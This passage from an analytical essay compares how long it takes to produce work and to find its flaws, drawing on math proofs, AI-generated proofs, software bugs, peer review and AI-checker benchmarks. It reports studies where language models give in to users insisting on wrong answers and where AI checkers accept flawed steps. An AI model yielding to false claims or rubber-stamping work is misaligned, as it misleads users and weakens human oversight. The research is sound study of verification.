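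The testers also have to compare people with similar knowledge. In METR's comparison, contractors took an average of 8 minutes to score a fix, while maintainers took 5 minutes to make some of the easier ones. Every problem was quicker to score than to fix, but comparing those two numbers would suggest that checking is harder than doing.

Work that is harder to produce is usually also longer and harder to check, so in most fields it is difficult to study the two difficulties separately. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) built problems that separate them for *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, a study of how often language models give in when a user insists on a wrong answer. They suspected that this depends on how hard the answer is to refute.

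One set of problems consists of systems of linear equations with four, six or eight unknowns. In one example, the first equation is

$$5x+y+3z+5w=-5$$

and the user insists that x = 2, y = −7, z = 4 and w = −3. Substituting these values gives 0, not −5, so the answer is wrong. Anyone who happened to check the third equation would be fooled, because the wrong answer satisfies it, but any of the other three gives it away.

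Solving a system gets much harder as the number of unknowns grows. The standard method takes 36 multiplications and divisions with four unknowns and 232 with eight, more than six times as many. Refuting the user's answer takes only one substitution in either case, and the number of multiplications only doubles, from four to eight.

Yang and colleagues also used logic puzzles about who lives in which house, where the difficulty of refuting an answer increases instead. Each puzzle has two versions with the same clues but different questions. In the easy version, one clue contradicts the user's answer. In the hard version, the model has to combine at least 4, 8, 12 or 16 clues to see that the answer is impossible, and a computer confirmed that no smaller set of clues would be enough. With their reasoning features switched off, eight models accepted the wrong answer in 6.4% of conversations when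 one clue refuted it, but in 48.0% when refuting it took 12 or 16.

The puzzles don't separate the difficulty of checking an answer from the difficulty of producing one as well as the equations do. A wrong answer to the easy question is easier to refute, but the question is also easier to answer, since a single clue gives the right answer. On the hard questions, models gave in 35.5% of the time when they couldn't solve the puzzle and only 3.5% of the time when they could. Some of the increase may therefore come from the difficulty of solving the puzzles rather than the difficulty of refuting a wrong answer.

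Yang and colleagues did not record times or test human readers, but their design would be easy to adapt. Researchers could give people wrong solutions to larger and larger systems of equations and time how long they take to find the error. Going from four unknowns to eight should at most double the times. If the times rose much faster than that, it would suggest that readers were solving the equations from scratch instead of just checking the answer. Researchers would then have to allow for that habit in fields where nobody knows the shortest way to refute a mistake.

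### What could mislead

Readers in a test know that some of the solutions probably contain planted flaws. An editor who sees one flawed report in fifty is likely to search less hard than a volunteer who expects one in two, so a test could make flaws look easier to find than they are in practice. The test doesn't have to use the real proportion of flawed solutions, because researchers can put that into the formula afterwards, but they can't correct for readers' expectations this way. They could give some groups a batch in which 5% of solutions are flawed and others a batch with 50%, then compare the detection curves. They could also hide a few flawed solutions in reviewers' normal work, with their employer's permission.

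The choice of fields is probably a bigger problem. The researchers have to know which solutions are flawed before they can mark anyone's answers, so the test would tend to use mathematics, programming and other subjects where the truth is easy to establish. METR's researchers say that automatic scoring is one way their tasks differ from real ones, and that it tends to make tasks less open-ended. If Wentworth is right that people already concentrate on work they can judge, a test limited to such fields would repeat the mistake he complains about.

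Researchers could test readers on old work whose faults took years to show, such as engineering plans, drug trials or economic forecasts from twenty years ago. Readers would look for the faults using only what people knew at the time. This is difficult because a well-informed reader may remember what happened. The test would also leave out open questions, such as whether a particular plan for controlling future AI systems would work. Researchers should keep the results for each field separate, because an average over many easy fields and a few hard ones would mostly reflect how many of each they had chosen.

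Finally, the times depend on the tools readers have. METR preferred tasks that people could do without general internet access, so that the difficulty wouldn't change if somebody posted a solution online. AI tools could change the difficulty much more. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a system that first proposes possible errors and then checks each one repeatedly. It found errors in published research papers that their authors later confirmed. With such a system, a reader might only have to confirm a flaw instead of finding it herself.

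Tools can also speed up production without speeding up checking. For *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026), researchers used language models to construct a counterexample about AdaBoost, a machine-learning algorithm. They had the models criticise the proposed solution, but still spent longer reviewing the argument themselves than they had spent producing it with the models. They blamed this mainly on gaps and ambiguities in the models' writing. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) adds that better models may help with checking, but may also produce more material to check or lead researchers into fields they know less well.

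A test would therefore need at least two groups of readers. One would use the same tools every year, so that researchers could compare results over time. The other would use the best tools available at the time, with human and machine hours recorded separately. If the second group's times fell from one year to the next while the first group's stayed the same, the improvement would come from the tools and not from easier flaws or better readers. Researchers would also have to measure production times again, because a tool that halves both the time to find a flaw and the time to write a solution doesn't make checking easier relative to producing.

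## Hours to years in mathematics and software

Flaws in mathematical proofs are among the best documented in any field, because mathematicians usually come to agree on whether a proof works and often record who found the mistake. The table gives four well-known cases. The times are calendar times, since nobody logged the hours readers spent.

| Proof | Time to produce | Time until someone found the flaw | Who found it |
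|---|---|---|---|
| Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, 1879 | No record | 11 years | Percy Heawood |
| Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 1993 | About 7 years | About 2 months | Nick Katz, a referee |
| Deolalikar's proof that P ≠ NP, 2010 | No reliable record | About a week | Researchers discussing it online |
| Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, 1998 | About 6 years | No fatal flaw in about 4 years of refereeing | Nobody |

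According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries with a common border differ. Alfred Kempe, a London barrister, tried to prove it by removing a country, colouring the rest of the map and putting the country back. If its neighbours already use all four colours, he frees one by swapping two colours along a chain of adjoining countries. In the hardest case he needs two swaps. Each swap works on its own, but Heawood drew a map of 25 countries where doing both gives two neighbours the same colour. His map is a witness, and a reader with coloured pencils can probably confirm the clash in under an hour. Peter Guthrie Tait published a different proof in 1880. Like Kempe's, it lasted eleven years before its flaw was found, in this case by Julius Petersen. The theorem is true, but nobody proved it until 1976.

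In the spring of 1993, before announcing his proof, Wiles gave a series of lectures on the part that later failed. Katz attended and noticed nothing wrong. That summer Katz refereed the written version line by line, sending Wiles a question whenever he got stuck, and one of the answers didn't hold up. Wiles needed about another year, and Richard Taylor's help, to get round the problem. Katz was as expert in the spring as in the summer, but a lecture leaves little time to stop and test a step, so his first check was much less thorough than his second.

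Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, sent colleagues a manuscript of about 100 pages in August 2010. Some critics looked for a false step, and the logician Neil Immerman found a serious one. Others checked whether the same argument would also prove something known to be false. Deolalikar reasoned from the way the solutions of certain logic puzzles cluster, but the solutions of another kind of puzzle cluster in much the same way, and computers can solve that kind quickly. A method that would "prove" those easy puzzles hard must be wrong. This test could expose a flawed long argument even when nobody can find the false step. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was sceptical before he had studied the details, and offered to add $200,000 of his own money to the prize if the proof held up.

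Calendar time is a poor guide to hours of reading. Suppose ten people each spent five hours on Kempe's paper before Heawood found the flaw, and fifty people spent an average of twenty hours each on Deolalikar's manuscript in its first week. Kempe's flaw would have survived 50 hours of reading, while Deolalikar's flaws would have taken 1,000 hours to find. These numbers are guesses, but the flaw that lasted eleven years could easily have been the quicker one to find.

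The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales's proof combined about 250 pages of text with large computer calculations. Twelve referees worked on it for about four years and reported that they were 99% certain it was right but couldn't check all the calculations. This is a rare observation of the time needed to accept a proof, though a censored one, because the referees stopped before the check was complete. If each referee averaged five hours a week, together they would have spent 12,000 hours in four years, equal to six years of full-time work for one person. In that case, checking the proof took about as much work as producing it and still left some doubt. Hales then led a project to write out the proof in enough detail for a computer to check every step, which took from 2003 to 2014.

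### Marking 1,860 steps

The hours are better recorded for shorter proofs. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 80 recent problems from mathematics competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. They had three AI models write solutions and kept 200 of them, containing 1,860 steps. Mathematicians, most of them with advanced degrees, checked every step with access to the official solutions. They marked 1,080 steps right and 780 wrong, including as wrong any step that relied on an earlier mistake.

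The marking took more than 500 hours, or at least two and a half hours per solution. Contestants at the Olympiad have four and a half hours for three problems, or an hour and a half each, though most don't solve the hardest ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the three models, took at most 15 minutes to write a solution. So people spent on average at least ten times as long checking a solution as that model spent producing one.

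This overstates how long a single reading took, because the 500 hours include a first marking and three rounds of review. If all four took equally long, one reading took about 40 minutes. That is still more than twice as long as Gemini needed, but much less than most people would need to solve an Olympiad problem. A person probably needed less time to check a solution than to produce one, but more time than the machine needed to produce it. The comparison with the machine is the one that matters to someone who delegates the work to it.

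Pandit and colleagues also had each model judge its own steps. For nearly every problem, the model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had got right when solving. They take this as a hopeful sign that checking tends to be easier than solving, and that a checker may not need to be as capable as the system it checks.

The comparison favours checking, though. Let s be the share of steps that are right, A the share of right steps that the checker accepts, and D the share of wrong steps that it catches. The share it judges correctly is

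$$sA+(1-s)D$$

A checker that accepts every step has A = 1 and D = 0, so it scores s, the same as the solver, without checking anything. If 55% of the steps are right, a checker that accepts 97% of those but catches only 20% of the wrong ones scores 62% and appears to beat the solver. If only 20% of the steps are right, tossing a coin would score about 50% and also appear to beat the solver. This matters because the weaker models in the study accepted almost every step.

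*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by measuring how much more often a model's answers are right once those a checker rejects are removed. A checker that accepts everything or tosses a coin gives a gain of zero. Across 37 models and nine sets of problems, models gained least from checking their own answers, and better solvers gained no more than worse ones. Models were most useful for checking the work of unrelated models, and the gains were largest on mathematical and logical problems.

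That doesn't quite refute the hopeful reading. In 96% of their answers, models from one family, Qwen3, rechecked their work without being asked, so their solutions may already include much of the benefit of checking. Lu and colleagues also tested weaker models than the best in Hard2Verify, on problems with short answers.

Checkers in Hard2Verify missed familiar kinds of mistakes. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that two expressions were equal everywhere but showed only that they were equal at one point. The human markers noticed, but an AI checker accepted the step, much as a reader who tried only n = 0 to 39 would accept the false claim about primes. In another solution, a model split a proof into cases and left one out, and the same checker missed the omission.

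### When the problem gets harder

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve more than 4,000 problems and judge one another's answers. They measured a problem's difficulty by how rarely the models solved it. As problems got harder, the models, including those that reason at length, became worse at recognising right answers, but there was no clear trend in how often the models caught wrong ones. The models caught wrong answers less often when stronger models had written them.

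Even when a checker catches the same share of wrong answers to hard problems as to easy ones, it misses more of them on hard problems, because more of the answers are wrong to begin with. The table shows 1,000 hypothetical answers to easy problems and 1,000 to hard ones. The checker catches 70% of wrong answers in both groups, but accepts 90% of right answers to easy problems and only 50% of those to hard ones.

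| | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 800 | 200 |
| Right answers accepted | 720 | 100 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 60 | 240 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 8% | 71% |

Most of the difference comes from the larger number of wrong answers. If the checker still accepted 90% of right answers to the hard problems, 57% of the answers it accepted would be wrong. Someone who delegates her hardest problems would therefore need a much better checker than someone who delegates easy ones, even if flaws are equally easy to see in both.

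These studies measure how often a checker is right, not how many hours it takes, so they can't show which flaws take one hour to find and which take a hundred. Pandit and colleagues came closest to measuring time by varying how long a model could reason. Letting one small model think for longer raised its score from 60 to 71 out of 100, while taking a majority vote among up to 16 of its hurried judgements barely helped. For that model at least, one long reading worked better than many short ones, which is a reason to doubt plans that divide a long report among reviewers with little time.

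### Proofs that arrive faster than people can read them

In February 2026, OpenAI ran a model on ten research problems whose authors had already solved them. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI said that at least five attempts had a high chance of being correct. It had also thought its attempt at problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind within a week, after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis. The organisers already knew the solutions, which probably made this quicker than it would be for an open problem.

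In September, OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. Whether this can happen under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), around 10,000 AI agents working at once produced the proof in about 88 hours. Another model then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and running the check.

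The check took about a fifth as long as finding the proof. Turning Hales's proof into something a computer could check had taken eleven years. The two proofs are very different, but the contrast suggests that machine-checking now takes far less time than it did.

People needed much longer. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) described mathematicians who had spent weeks trying to follow the 166-page paper. Few of them thought the result was wrong, because the Lean code had passed, but James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult for people to learn anything from the proof.

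Four weeks after the announcement, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge reported that the Lean proof doesn't match the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* adds that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the computer has checked one, and people still have to check the other by reading it.

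The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, requires a much longer wait before it accepts a solution. The solution must appear in an approved publication and then survive at least two years of scrutiny, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*. OpenAI has said it won't claim the prize.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, covering 372 groups of related results. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that the company withdrew three of them less than 24 hours later because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two others that depended on it. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts, correcting proofs, statements and citations.

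Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. In either case, someone found a fatal flaw in research-level mathematics within a day. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this shouldn't be read as an error rate because they were the ones whose problems turned up first.

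As of late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious. He worries about the results without a Lean proof.

As a rough estimate of the backlog, if each of the 372 groups has one main result, about 216 have no Lean proof. If an expert needs 40 hours to check each one, checking them all would take 8,640 hours, or more than four years of full-time work for one person. OpenAI says the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, or about 650 hours for all 216. Checking would then take about 13 times as long as producing.

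But production time includes failed attempts. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each took three hours, the total was 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each of the 372 groups. By that count, checking takes about as long as producing. The machine's hours are much easier to buy, though, because each of these subjects has a limited number of experts.

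The manuscripts also test Christiano's advice to reject anything one can't follow. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said that if a stranger had emailed him some of them, he would probably have deleted them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a colleague tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it straight in the bin. Christiano's rule protects readers from bad proofs and takes only minutes to apply, but readers who followed it would also have rejected the Navier–Stokes paper, whose result seems to be right. Rejecting whatever is unclear works well when someone else can offer something clearer, but nobody else was offering these results.

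The same mathematician showed one of the high-profile results to another AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which called it a "serious hallucination" that needed a complete expert audit. This left her with conflicting answers from two models and no quick way to tell which was wrong.

Some results have remained in this state for weeks. One of the October manuscripts claims to prove a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article from late November, quotes the number theorist Dongryul Kim as saying that the result had simplified his own work. But the proof still hadn't been verified, and he didn't know whether anyone understood it. If it is flawed, work that relies on it may fail too, as two manuscripts did when the sign error was found.

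OpenAI has also announced, but not released, a 1,147-page proof concerning the Yang–Mills problem, a Millennium problem from theoretical physics. A committee of five physicists will decide when to publish it, and they say they first want to be convinced that it is correct. Nobody else can look for a flaw until then. Checking can also be quick, if 72news.ru is right that researchers verified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis only days after Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced it in November. The summary doesn't explain how they verified it.

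### What Lean checks and what a reader still has to check

Once a proof passes Lean, nobody needs to search it for false steps. Someone who doubts the Navier–Stokes result can run the check herself instead of searching all 166 pages, and a wrong sign at any step would make the check fail. The check does not show whether the statement proved is the right one.

noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists three things that Lean's core program doesn't settle:

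- The proof may assume extra axioms, which are statements taken as true without proof.
- It may contain a placeholder where the proof of some intermediate claim should be, or hand part of the check to other software that one would also have to trust.
- The statement in Lean may not mean the same thing as the theorem in the paper.

In Lean, a single command lists every axiom a theorem relies on. Checking that the formal statement is the intended one is much harder, because no program can compare it with what the mathematician meant. Lean's conventions can also be surprising. For example, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, not −2. Someone who forgets this could write a statement that looks deep but is true for a trivial reason, and Lean would accept the proof. The checker has to read the final statement and every definition it depends on, which is usually far less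 than the whole proof but requires knowing both the subject and Lean.

Hansen's finding concerns a fourth gap, between the Lean proof and the paper. A mathematician can use the theorem even if the paper's proof is wrong, but she needs that proof to be right if she wants to use its method. If the two proofs differ, the Lean check doesn't establish that the paper's proof is right.

Lean doesn't check where a proof's ideas came from. In August OpenAI released ten results with Lean proofs. *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000* (Vidmar, 2026) reports that two mathematicians recognised their own arguments in them, without any citation. Whether the missing citations are a flaw depends on what the proof is for, since an engineer who needs the theorem can ignore them but a journal editor probably can't.

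Researchers can also choose problems whose solutions are easy to check. Epoch AI, which tests AI systems on advanced mathematics, has a collection of open problems whose solutions a computer can check, so that nobody has to review an AI-written proof. It also has a set of problems studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős, already stated in Lean, for which models must supply complete Lean proofs. Choosing problems this way is sensible, but Wentworth complains about this kind of selection.

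### Holes in widely used code

Security holes can go unnoticed for years in programs that millions of people rely on. The Heartbleed bug entered OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the traffic on the internet, at the end of 2011, after another developer had reviewed the change. A computer could send OpenSSL a short message, give its length as 64 kilobytes, and request it back. OpenSSL didn't check the length, so it returned the message along with whatever was next to it in memory, which could include passwords. Two groups discovered the hole independently, and it became public in April 2014. Anyone could confirm it by sending such a message. Shellshock, a hole in a program that runs typed commands, dated from 1989 and went undiscovered for about 25 years.

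Famous bugs are probably unusual, but ordinary ones also last for years. Alexopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, estimated how long vulnerabilities remained in large open-source projects before somebody fixed them. The average was about four years, ranging from roughly two in the Chromium browser to seven in OpenSSL. The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, in which the share of holes still open after t years is

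$$e^{-t/4}$$

for an average of four years. By this formula, 37% are still open after four years and 8% after ten. An unusual feature of the exponential distribution is that age makes no difference to an individual hole. One that has already lasted ten years has a 78% chance of lasting another, exactly the same as a new one. Old code is safer because people have fixed most of its original holes, not because those that remain are about to be found.

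The true times are probably longer, because the study could only count vulnerabilities that somebody eventually discovered. But these are also calendar times, and very few OpenSSL users ever read its code.

Experiments avoid this problem by having somebody read the code. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced developers weren't necessarily better. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of their success may have come from flagging code more readily.

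Two later experiments suggest that what reviewers find depends heavily on what they are looking for. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 people a code change to review, and found that asking them to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to detect its vulnerability. Adding a checklist didn't help significantly more, even when tailored to that vulnerability. This supports the worry that a test of checking will make flaws seem easier to find than they are.

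But people don't always find a flaw, even when they're told there is one. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) tested 146 people on a program that failed to check what its users typed in, a common and easily fixed mistake. Many who missed it at first found it once the researchers told them that the code contained a vulnerability, but 60 people (41%) still couldn't. Christiano's argument relies on knowing where a flaw is, which helps more than just knowing that it exists.

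None of these experiments involved close to a hundred hours of reading. Reviews in McAleese and colleagues' study of CriticGPT typically lasted about 50 minutes, and reviewers with a week might have caught many of the bugs they missed. Experiments this short can give the first point on a detection curve, but they can't show how fast the curve rises afterwards.

### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

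Programmers often run tests, which take seconds, instead of reading code. In August 2025 METR published a comparison of test results with the judgement of a person reading the same code. Its researchers gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model that newer ones have since overtaken. The agent didn't see the tests that the projects' programmers had written for those tasks.

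Its code passed all the tests 38% of the time, with a wide margin of error. The researchers then read 15 of its submissions, four of which had passed. They judged that none could be merged into the project without substantial further work. Of the four that passed, all had inadequate tests of their own, three lacked proper documentation, and one didn't do its main job correctly.

Whether these defects matter depends on what the code is for. Someone who wants a program to run once on her laptop can ignore missing documentation. But both projects have hundreds of contributors who need to understand one another's code years later, so for them missing documentation is a reason to reject the work. METR's researchers point out that many projects have lower standards. The tests quickly and accurately checked something narrower than what the projects wanted, as Wentworth would expect.

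The result also gives rough figures for whether delegating would have saved time. The projects' own programmers took an average of 78 minutes per task. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make one of the agent's submissions fit to merge, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. If those estimates leave out the time needed to find what was wrong, delegating saves time only when finding it takes less than 36 minutes, or 52 minutes for code that passed the tests.

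The estimates are very rough. The researchers hadn't worked on the projects, and they compared the agent's code with the finished human version, which the person receiving the code wouldn't have. Most of the defects they found, such as missing documentation, are ones a reader notices within minutes. A subtle error in the code's main function could easily take longer than 36 minutes to find, and then it would have been quicker to write the code oneself.

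## Research papers and research ideas: what a few hours of review miss

Before a journal accepts a paper, it usually asks a few researchers in the field to look for flaws. In 1998 Fiona Godlee of the BMJ, a medical journal, and two colleagues tested how many they catch. They took a paper that the journal was about to publish, inserted eight errors and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied spotted a median of two. Nobody spotted more than five, and 16% spotted none. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor making reviewers sign their reports changed the number of errors they found.

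The same year, William Baxt and colleagues had 203 reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine* assess an invented manuscript full of major and minor errors (described in KevinMD, 2013). On average, the reviewers missed about two thirds of the major errors, and about two thirds of the reviewers didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

The largest of these experiments involved 607 BMJ reviewers. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) report in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* that each reviewer received the same three papers over several months, with nine major and five minor errors planted in each paper. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30%.

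*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that reviewers who had received some training spent an average of 117 minutes on a paper, and those who hadn't spent 109. That is close to the couple of hours in which Aschenbrenner said he could judge a paper, though reviewers in surveys tend to report spending about five hours on a typical review.

This gives one point on a detection curve, with reviewers catching about 30% of major errors in two hours. Most flawed papers have fewer than nine major errors, so suppose that 30% of the papers a journal receives contain exactly one. If a reviewer finds nothing in two hours, the chance that the paper is flawed falls only from 30% to 23%. If a second reviewer, working independently, also finds nothing, it falls to about 17%.

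One fatal flaw is enough to reject a paper, and *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) suggests that some reviewers stopped looking once they had found enough to do so. They may therefore have been able to find more errors than they reported. But stopping early can't fully explain the low counts, because reviewers who didn't reject the papers had no such reason to stop, yet they found fewer errors than those who did. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned the most commonly noticed error, a biased way of assigning participants to groups, compared with less than 40% of the others.

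Training helped a little. Reviewers who attended a one-day workshop found an average of 2.96 major errors in the next paper, and those who worked through a self-study package found 3.14, compared with 2.13 for reviewers without training. About six months after the training, the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant. About four fifths of the participants had expected their reviews to improve. Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, reviewed ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

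Choosing better reviewers might work better than training them, if editors knew whom to choose. In Godlee's experiment, about 10% of reviewers would have found no errors if they'd all had the same 25% chance of spotting each one. In fact 16% found none, which suggests that some were less careful or less able than others. But experience and academic rank didn't predict who wrote better reviews in a study of 2,856 reviews by 308 reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, according to KevinMD.

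Reviewers also search harder when they don't like the result, so the time it takes to find a flaw depends partly on their attitude to the paper. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises an experiment in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals each read one of two versions of a paper, which differed only in whether they reported that a treatment made a difference. Reviewers found more errors in the version that reported no difference, and gave the methods of the other version higher marks.

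All of these errors were planted, and BMJ reviewers don't usually see papers with nine major errors. Some of Schroter's participants discovered that the papers were altered versions of published ones, which led a few to assume the papers were good and others to look harder for errors. The evidence on natural flaws is similar, though. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the places where reports of medical trials omitted or obscured something they should have stated.

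Flaws that get past reviewers can last for years. In 2013 Grant Steen, Arturo Casadevall and Ferric Fang reported that 2,047 papers in the medical database PubMed were retracted an average of 33 months after publication. Like the lifetimes of software bugs, this is calendar time and leaves out flaws that nobody has discovered. It also includes time journals spent investigating flaws that somebody had already reported.

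### Spending a hundred hours on one idea

A reviewer at least sees a paper's results, but someone deciding which research to fund sees only a plan. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) measured how much experts' opinions of a plan change after somebody carries it out.

The ideas came from an earlier study in which experts rated proposals for new ways of prompting language models. Human experts had written some of the proposals, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the others. The raters didn't know which were which, and they preferred the AI system's ideas.

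For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one idea, chosen at random from their preferred topics. Nineteen received a human idea and 24 an AI idea, again without knowing the source. They had three months to write the code, run the experiments and describe the results in a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 113 hours on each human idea and 94 on each AI idea. A panel of 58 experts, who also didn't know the source, then wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects, spending about 53 minutes on each.

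The table shows the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Rating | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas were rated higher than the human ideas on every measure before execution and lower on every measure afterward. The differences after execution could be due to chance, since none is statistically significant when each idea counts once. But the AI ideas' ratings fell significantly more than the human ideas' ratings on all four measures.

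The steady average ratings for human ideas don't show that the first raters judged those ideas well. An average can stay the same even when the ranking of the ideas changes, and the ratings before and after execution were mostly weakly correlated. Among the AI ideas, those the first raters found most exciting even tended to be rated less exciting after execution.

The written comments help explain what changed. The first raters had no results, so they often judged an idea as if it would work. One wrote that an AI idea for reducing bias would deserve publication if the experiments succeeded, but that the method might turn out to be useless. The later reviewers could see the results, and one pointed out that an elaborate method called Empathetic Cascading Networks did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy.

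Reviewers of the finished projects also criticized flaws that the first raters had mostly overlooked, such as unusual measures of success, comparisons with only the simplest alternatives, and heavy computing requirements. A careful reader of the proposals could perhaps have spotted some of these, but couldn't have known just from reading them that Empathetic Cascading Networks would fail.

This is close to a direct observation of a flaw that a short reading misses and a hundred hours of work reveal. Carrying out an AI idea took 94 hours and reviewing the result took 53 minutes, so finding that the idea was weak took more than 100 times as long as confirming it. Carrying out an idea cost an average of about $2,700 in pay, and a review cost $50.

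The 94 hours are probably an upper limit on the time it takes to find that a method doesn't work. A participant may have realised in the first week that the method didn't work, and spent the rest of the time finishing the experiments and writing the paper. Si and colleagues could have measured the time to find the problem much more precisely by asking participants to note when they first thought the method didn't work.

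Christiano said that checking machine learning research is easier than producing it if the reader can inspect the code or wait for someone to replicate the result. A new idea has no code or result to check until somebody spends the hundred hours carrying it out. A language model can write a proposal in minutes, so checking its ideas this way takes far longer than producing them. The later reviews support Christiano's other claim, that people can recognise a weakness once somebody shows it to them.

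The study covered only 43 projects, and one person carried out each idea, so a clumsy attempt could have made a good idea look bad. Participants also spent 19 fewer hours on the AI ideas. But reviewers gave both groups of projects almost identical marks for code quality and for how faithfully participants followed the plan.

Some changes made ideas worse. The first raters of one AI proposal were excited by its plan to have native speakers of different languages judge the model's answers. That was too expensive, so the participant used a language model instead, and a reviewer then criticised the lack of human judges. Participants dropped human evaluation from six AI ideas in this way, but the overall result stayed the same when Si and colleagues left those six out.

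Different people gave the ratings before and after, and they were judging different things, which is harder to allow for. A reviewer may hold a paper to a higher standard than a plan, which could explain why even the human ideas lost 0.6 points overall, but not why the AI ideas lost so much more. The study also covered only prompting methods, which are quick to try. An idea that requires training a large model or following patients for five years would take much longer to test.

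### Catching a bad plan before anyone runs it

Some plans are flawed whatever the results, because the experiment can't test what it is supposed to test. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined whether AI models can recognise such plans. They used a model to extract the hypothesis and experimental plan, without the results, from papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine learning conference. They then labelled 641 proposals sound and 458 unsound, based on the conference reviewers' ratings of each paper's soundness, and left out papers with middling scores or too much disagreement between reviewers.

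Twelve models judged the 1,099 proposals. On average, they approved 92% of the sound ones and 74% of the unsound ones. When told to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, they approved only 36% of the sound proposals and 20% of the unsound ones.

The stricter instructions made the models more negative but no better at telling the two groups apart. A model that approves proposals at random would approve the same share of each group, so the gap between the two shares is a simple measure of how well a model distinguishes them. The average gap was 18 percentage points with the ordinary instructions and 16 with the strict ones, but Claude Opus 4.6's gap increased from 25 points to 39, while GPT-5.4's fell from 39 to zero because it rejected everything.

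A laboratory that used an average model to decide which experiments to run would benefit little. In this collection, 42% of proposals are unsound, compared with 37% of the proposals that the models approved under the ordinary instructions. The strict instructions would reduce this to 28%, but the laboratory would reject almost two thirds of its sound proposals.

Some of the models' apparent mistakes may not be mistakes, because ICLR's reviewers saw complete papers and may have called some unsound for problems that only the results revealed. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. The models still approved 65% of those that the researchers considered unsound, so hidden results can't explain most of the failure. But only one researcher judged each proposal, and another might have disagreed.

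### When experts disagree about whether there is a flaw

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark for AI safety research, shows more clearly how much experts disagree. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, and ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

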